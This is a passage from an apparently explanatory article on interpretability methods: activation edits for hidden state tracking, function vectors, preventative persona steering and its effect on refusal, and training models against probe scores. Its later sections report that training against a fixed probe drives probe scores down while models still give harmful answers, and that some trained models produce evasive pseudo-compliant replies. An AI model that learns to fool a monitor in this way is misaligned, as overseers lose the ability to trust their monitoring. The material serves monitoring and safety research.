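| Q | +j | −j |
| T | −i | +i |

An edit that only made "minus" more likely would give the right sign after Q but the wrong one after T. To get both right, the model has to apply the move to the edited state.

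Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on this task and on a second version with a different rule for the hidden bit. To make the edit, they took the difference between the average activations for the two states and kept only the part within a 16-dimensional subspace, which they had computed from such differences on separate data. They applied the edit to one token at layer 12.

The next hidden bit matched the edited state on 80% of test items in the quaternion version and 91% in the other. Edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or at right angles to the chosen one, gave about 2%. (The items were ones where the written and edited states lead to different bits, so an edit without any effect should score near zero.)

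Two further tests checked that the edit had supplied a state and not an answer:

- **Swapping the move.** With the same edited state, the team changed the next move so that the correct bit changed too. The model gave the bit for the actual move more often than the bit for the other move, by 57 percentage points in the quaternion version and 68 in the second.
- **A conflicting continuation.** They took the activation from a real occurrence of the edited state, in a text where the next bit had been different from the one now required. The model followed the current move on 80% and 90% of items, and the continuation from the other text on the remaining 20% and 10%.

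A probe couldn't have predicted which models would pass. The hidden bit was perfectly readable at the edited token in the original Qwen model and in a version fine-tuned only on final answers, because the bit is the token itself. But the same edit left the next bit at chance in both models. Only the model trained to write every intermediate state used the edited value. The result also held in Mistral-7B, with 93% and 94% agreement.

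Editing a single direction was enough in the quaternion version. In the second version, editing only the leading direction of the subspace failed, and the edit required two directions. An experimenter who had tried only the leading direction would have concluded that the model didn't use the state.

When Qwen wrote its own trace before the edit, the next bit matched the edited state on 66% and 90% of items. The 66% result fell short of the 70% threshold for success that Shih and colleagues had set in advance. The final answers matched the edited state on 72% and 85% of items.

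### Steering that reaches the answer by another route

Shih and colleagues then tried to change the hidden bit with function vectors. To make a function vector, an experimenter finds attention heads that help the model perform a task and averages their outputs over examples. The experimenter then adds the vector to the activation in a new prompt.

In the quaternion version, this produced the intended next state on 64.3% of new items, not far below the 80% from the state edit. But only 5.7 to 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace. Shih and colleagues conclude that function vectors don't simply write to the state they had identified, though later layers might still convert the vector's effect into such a change.

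The low percentage could be misleading, because the vector was 2.19 times as long as the state edit. The median cosine between the two was 0.254, so the vector's component along the state edit was about 0.254 × 2.19 = 0.56 times the state edit's length. The vector therefore contained more than half of the state edit, along with a much larger part in other directions. An experimenter could find out which part mattered by repeating the move-swap test with each part applied separately.

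Shih and colleagues also studied two ordinary language tasks, converting verbs to the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English words into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. They made the task unclear by shuffling the answers in the prompt's examples, then tried to restore the right answer by steering. For comparison, they measured how far the activation at the same place moves when the examples are correct. The effects below are shares of the gain from inserting the correct prompt's activations at all later layers.

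| Edit at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector for a different task, same length | 67% | −3% |

The full-strength vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At natural size, they had almost no effect. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the past-tense vector, so the past-tense vector's success is no evidence that Qwen represented the past tense. In Llama, the effect was specific to the right vector, but that alone doesn't show that the vector recreated the model's normal state.

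These comparisons cover one task and one layer in each model, which the team chose because steering worked well there. The edits also changed only the last token of the prompt. The model may normally represent the task across several tokens or layers, in which case no natural-sized change at a single place could be enough.

Another experiment assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then reversed the assignment. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%. The effect of steering didn't reverse when the assignment did, so the vector wasn't a general signal for "the correct answer".

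### Consequences of a concept without a known rule

An experimenter can write down what should follow if the model represents the user as less sad, even though sadness has no exact rules like those of multiplication. The most useful predictions are those that differ from what the edit's direct effect on word choice would produce.

In the dog example, he could fix the conversation, including the reply, and ask the model different questions at the end while the edit is on:

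| Question | If the model represents her as less sad | If the edit only favours cheerful words |
|---|---|---|
| Is she mournful or cheerful? | More "cheerful" | More "cheerful" |
| Which word is the opposite of her mood, mournful or cheerful? | More "mournful" | More "cheerful" |
| Would she choose plan K7 (a party tonight) or M2 (a quiet evening)? | More K7 | No change |
| In how many weeks will she feel ready for another dog? | A smaller number | No change |

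The first question can't separate the two explanations. The second serves the same purpose as the swapped move, because the correct answer is a sadder word when the user is less sad. In the third, the answer is a meaningless name, like the zones in Berg and Kaiser's experiment, and swapping the names between the plans controls for any preference for one name.

For the first two questions, let g be the change that the edit causes in the log probability of "mournful" minus that of "cheerful". The calculation that Shih and colleagues used for their reversed labels then splits the effect into two parts:

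part that follows the meaning = (g for her mood − g for the opposite) / 2

part tied to the words = (g for her mood + g for the opposite) / 2

If g is −0.9 for the first question and +0.7 for the second, the part that follows the meaning is −0.8 and the part tied to the words is −0.1. If g is −0.9 for the first and −0.7 for the second, the part that follows the meaning is −0.1 and the part tied to the words is −0.8, so most of the edit's effect is tied to the words.

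Before looking at any edited results, the experimenter should ask the unedited model the same questions about a user whose dog has recovered, to see whether it draws the expected conclusions and how strongly. If it gives the same number of weeks for both users, he should drop that question, because the edit couldn't be expected to change the answer. He should also apply the edit at the last layer only, where it can change the words but not the reasoning, and confirm that the answers to the last two questions stay the same. Finally, he should repeat the test with random directions and with a direction for another emotion.

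Passing such a test is weaker evidence than passing the state-tracking tests, because the rule for quaternions gives one correct next state, while less sadness predicts only the direction in which an answer should shift. Different concepts can also have the same consequences. For example, a user who is less sad or less tired would be more likely to choose the party, so the list needs questions that separate sadness from tiredness and fear.

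A failure is also harder to interpret in the conversation than in the state-tracking task, where one token held the value that the trained model used for the next step. In the conversation, many tokens indicate that the dog has died, and the model can infer how the user feels from any of them. It may answer one question from the edited activations and another from the words. If only some of the consequences appear, the edit may have changed only one of several places where the model represents her sadness, or the questions where they appeared may have been easier to influence for a reason the experimenter didn't anticipate.

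## When the model is trained under the intervention

All the tests so far keep the model's weights fixed. Suppose the operator instead fine-tunes the model from the dog example, that is, continues its training on new examples, with either a push along w or a penalty on high sadness scores. Training adjusts the weights in response, and the adjustment remains after he removes the push or penalty.

Training also undermines the score read just before the edit. That score isolates changes in the text only while the layers up to the hook layer stay the same, so after training it can move even on identical words. The check still works if the experimenter trains only the layers above the hook layer, but fine-tuning usually changes every layer.

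### Comparing the original and the trained model

The replacement is to have both models read the same texts with no edit in either. Let x0 be a reply by the original model and x1 a reply by the trained one. S₀ is the mean probe score when the original model reads a text, and S₁ is the score when the trained model reads it:

shift in representation = S₁(x0) − S₀(x0)

content effect = S₀(x1) − S₀(x0)

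This is the four-cell design again, with the trained weights in place of the edit. Suppose the operator has fine-tuned the model with a penalty on sadness:

| | Original model reads | Trained model reads | Change due to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| x0, written by the original model | 3.0 | 1.2 | −1.8 |
| x1, written by the trained model | 2.6 | 0.7 | −1.9 |
| Change due to the text | −0.4 | −0.5 | |

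An operator who sees only each model's score on its own replies sees a drop of 2.3 units, from 3.0 to 0.7. Of that drop, 1.8 units come from a change in how the model represents the same words, 0.4 from the new wording and 0.1 from the interaction between the two. The replies may be nearly as mournful as before, but an independent judge would have to decide that.

Fine-tuning can move the score even without the penalty, so the experimenter should train a second copy on the same data with the penalty off. If that copy scores 2.7 on x0, then 0.3 of the 1.8 units come from ordinary training and the other 1.5 from the penalty.

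Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, use the same kind of comparison for models trained with reinforcement learning. They measure the shift as the difference between the probe's scores on the trained and original models' activations, and track the part due to the text by testing the probe on the original model's activations. Overall, they find that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it works during training.

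If a probe outputs a probability, the experimenter should convert it back to the raw score before subtracting. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, but their raw scores differ by 2.3.

A shift of −1.8 on one reply doesn't show whether the model still distinguishes sad texts from neutral ones. To test this, the experimenter runs labelled texts of both kinds through the original and trained models. Suppose the original model's scores average 6 for sad texts and 2 for neutral ones. If the trained model's averages are 4.2 and 0.2, all the scores have moved down together and the gap of 4 remains. The AUROC would not change, because the ranking of the scores stays the same. An alarm set at 5 would now miss the average sad text, but lowering the threshold would fix this. If the trained model's averages are instead 4.2 and 2.0, the gap has shrunk to 2.2.

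The sadness signal may also have moved to another direction, so the experimenter should train a new probe on the trained model's activations as well.

### Preventative steering

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions for character traits such as malice or sycophancy. A persona vector is the mean activation on responses that show the trait minus the mean activation on responses that don't. They proposed adding this vector during fine-tuning on data that might teach the trait, then removing it before the model is used. This method, called preventative steering, seems backwards at first because it pushes the model towards the trait it is meant to prevent.

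The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual explanation, that the vector relieves the model of the need to shift along that direction to fit the data. Suppose the model has a score of 2 along the trait direction, and the training data fit best at a score of 6. Suppose also that training closes this gap completely:

| The vector adds | Score at the start, with the vector | Training changes the score by | Score after the vector is removed |
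|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | +4 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | +1 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | −2 | 0 |

In the second row, the vector already supplies most of the trait, so the model learns little of it. In the last row, the vector supplies too much, and training changes the weights to counteract the excess. This resembles compensation, but the change is learned, and it leaves the model below its original score.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found this overshoot in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on malicious answers while adding the "evil" vector at layer 20. A judge model rated how evil the trained models' answers were, from 0 to 100. The average score was about 92 after ordinary fine-tuning and 33 after preventative steering.

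They also compared the original and trained models on the same training texts, with the vector removed. The score along the evil direction was 5.7 higher than the original model's after ordinary fine-tuning and 7.0 lower after preventative steering. Because the texts were identical, these changes are shifts in representation. Training with the vector therefore lowered the score by 12.7 relative to ordinary fine-tuning. In a separate record of the steered training, the score settled at its new level and hardly changed during the second half.

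Grant and colleagues used the gradient to see which way training pushed the activations at the start. The gradient shows how a small change in each activation would change the training loss (the model's error in predicting the next token). Without the vector, moving the activations further along the evil direction would have reduced the loss, but with the vector at their usual strength of 2, moving them the opposite way would have reduced it. A random vector of the same length didn't reverse the push along the evil direction, and 98% of the trait remained after training with it. This makes it unlikely that the model merely learned to be evil whenever its activations contained something unusual.

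But the context mattered somewhat. When Grant and colleagues changed the system prompt between training and testing, most of the evil that remained after preventative steering disappeared.

The results only partly fit the relief explanation. If the vector simply accounted for the malicious content, it should make the data easier to predict. It did so at low strengths, and the loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75. At 2, the loss was 3.97, higher than the 3.70 without any vector, yet the protection was better than at lower strengths. At 9, the protection was nearly complete, with an evil score of 2.8. Strong preventative steering thus seems to work at least partly by making training push against the trait.

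Grant and colleagues tested this by changing the gradient directly, with no vector present. They did this at every layer during one pass through the malicious data:

- When they forced the component along the evil direction to push against the trait, the evil score was 0.5, compared with 90.0 after normal training.
- When they removed that component, the score was still 89.6.

The model could therefore still learn the trait through other directions after the pressure along this one was removed. Removing the component during preventative steering raised the evil score from 23.6 to 43.2, so only part of the protection depended on that component.

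Overshoot could also explain a result on harmless data. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, used the method on medical data that doesn't teach hallucination or sycophancy. Both traits fell from their original levels to about zero. If fitting the data doesn't require the trait, everything the vector adds is surplus, and pushing the score down would reduce the training loss.

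In the same work, training a model on 1,000 new facts also made it more likely to hallucinate. Without steering, the model answered 93% of questions about the new facts correctly. Preventative steering brought hallucination back to its original level and lowered accuracy to 79%. Steering against hallucination after training reduced hallucination by the same amount, but lowered accuracy to 37%.

### Side effects on refusal

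Chen and Arditi measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and found that preventative steering preserved it. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* tests whether the method also leaves refusal of harmful requests unchanged. The study fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on data that teach sycophancy or hallucination. During training, it added the matching persona vector at one layer, at strengths from 0 to 3. It then ran three safety benchmarks: HarmBench, which measures the share of attacks that obtain harmful help; StrongREJECT, which scores how harmful the answers are; and the unsafe prompts from XSTest.

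The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on refusal than on hallucination. The table shows HarmBench attack success:

| Model | Fine-tuned without the vector | Fine-tuned with the vector at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Hallucination stayed at 70% or above in every model. Most of the safety improvement had already happened at a strength of 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96%. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of strengths, and coherence stayed flat or rose slightly. An evaluation that measured only capability and the target trait would have missed the method's largest effect.

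Grant and colleagues also found a weak effect on hallucination. They steered Qwen2.5-7B against it at one layer, as in the audit, and the trait score fell only from 99 to 86. Chen and Arditi got a better result, but they steered at every layer and trained on different data, and either difference could explain it.

With the sycophancy vector, the changes in safety were smaller and differed in direction across benchmarks. In Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In the larger Qwen model, HarmBench ended where it had started, StrongREJECT fell from 67% to 61%, and XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%.

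The hallucination vector may have improved safety largely by preventing damage from the fine-tuning data. Without the vector, models fine-tuned on the hallucination data were far more open to attack than models fine-tuned on the sycophancy data, so the hallucination data seem to have weakened refusal. The audit reports safety scores only for fine-tuned models, so we can't tell whether training with the vector left refusal at its original level or raised it. Each result also comes from a single training run. Running the original and trained models on the same harmful requests and comparing their scores along a refusal direction would show whether the vector had changed how the model represents such requests.

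### Penalising a probe score

A developer can also put the probe into the training objective. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) does this for harmfulness and dishonesty. At each step, the model writes completions, a probe scores every token, and the token adds to the loss

max(0, 1 + z)

where z is the probe's raw score and positive values indicate harm. A token with a score of 3 costs 4, and one at −1 or lower costs nothing. A second term keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original.

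For harmfulness, the study used Mistral 7B, which has little built-in refusal, and Llama 3 8B with its refusal direction projected out. It compared a fixed probe, a probe continually updated to fit the model's current activations, and a new probe trained from scratch after every step.

With fixed probes, the penalty fell to zero but the models still gave harmful answers. StrongREJECT scores, which here range from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. The probe scores of harmful and harmless completions had fallen together, as in the example where averages of 6 and 2 became 4.2 and 0.2. A newly trained probe could still easily tell the two kinds of text apart, with an AUROC of 0.88 in Mistral and 0.90 in Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before this training. The original model would presumably still score these completions as harmful, because neither its weights nor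 the kind of text had changed. The content effect would then be small, and an operator would know not to trust the lower scores.

With updated probes, the completions did change. Harmfulness fell while the models kept at least 95% of their average performance on three general benchmarks. But the models rarely refused outright. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, Llama described a "bomb" chicken recipe. Other replies looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, and many were broken text, especially in Mistral. Part of the fall in harmfulness therefore reflects damage to the models' output. Because general performance stayed high, that damage is mostly confined to harmful requests.

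The results for honesty were cleaner. On questions that pressed Qwen3-14B to contradict its stated beliefs, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of 16. The replies stayed coherent and on topic, and the model more often challenged false claims.

Probes trained from scratch after every step gave similar results for harmfulness, so refitting the probe mattered more than the method of refitting. By the end of training, the refitted probes had rotated up to about 90° from the original, so an experimenter who tracks only the original direction may miss the signal.

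The angle doesn't show how far the representation moved, though. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained ten probes on one unchanged model, each using a different sample of the same data. The average cosine between the probes was 0.25, an angle of about 75°. Experimenters should measure this spread in the original model before interpreting a rotation.

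After training with updated probes, new probes still detected harmfulness (AUROC 0.85 to 0.90) and dishonesty (AUROC 0.98 to 0.99). This test used held-out labelled texts, so it shows that the trained model still represents harm in what it reads. It's weaker evidence that a probe would catch the harmful replies the trained model still writes. New probes can still react to single words, such as "bomb" in a harmless dessert recipe that the trained Llama wrote.

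### When a fixed probe labels the text

Wehner and Fritz used fixed probes in two ways to train Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. In the first, they fine-tuned it on toxic comments and added the probe's toxicity probability to the loss. In the second, they generated five answers to each prompt with the original model and used the probe to pick the least and most toxic. They then trained the model to prefer the least toxic answer over the most toxic one. For comparison, they also picked answers with a text classifier, which they used to measure toxicity in all the results.

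| Training | Toxic completions | AUROC of the probe used in training | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | — | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.973 |
| Preferences picked by the classifier | 11% | — | 0.770 |
| Preferences picked by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.926 |

Before training, 22 to 23% of completions were toxic. The test used 100 prompts, so the penalty's apparent benefit of 3 percentage points is a difference of three completions and could easily be chance. Using a fixed probe to pick preferred answers had a much clearer effect on the text.

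The difference may come from how the probe is used. When its score is a penalty, the gradient passes through the probe into the model, so training can lower the score by changing the activations without changing what the model writes. When the probe is used to pick answers, it only labels existing texts, and the model learns from their words. A fixed probe therefore doesn't always fail as a training signal.

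Toxicity was harder for new probes to detect after training on the classifier's preferences than after training on the probe's. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on preferences based on probe scores pushes the model to keep the features the probe uses. They ran each condition only once and describe the results as noisy, so testing this explanation would take more runs. They also can't tell whether the model stopped representing toxic content while it wrote, or still represented it but produced harmless text. Running the original and trained models over the same completions would help distinguish these possibilities.
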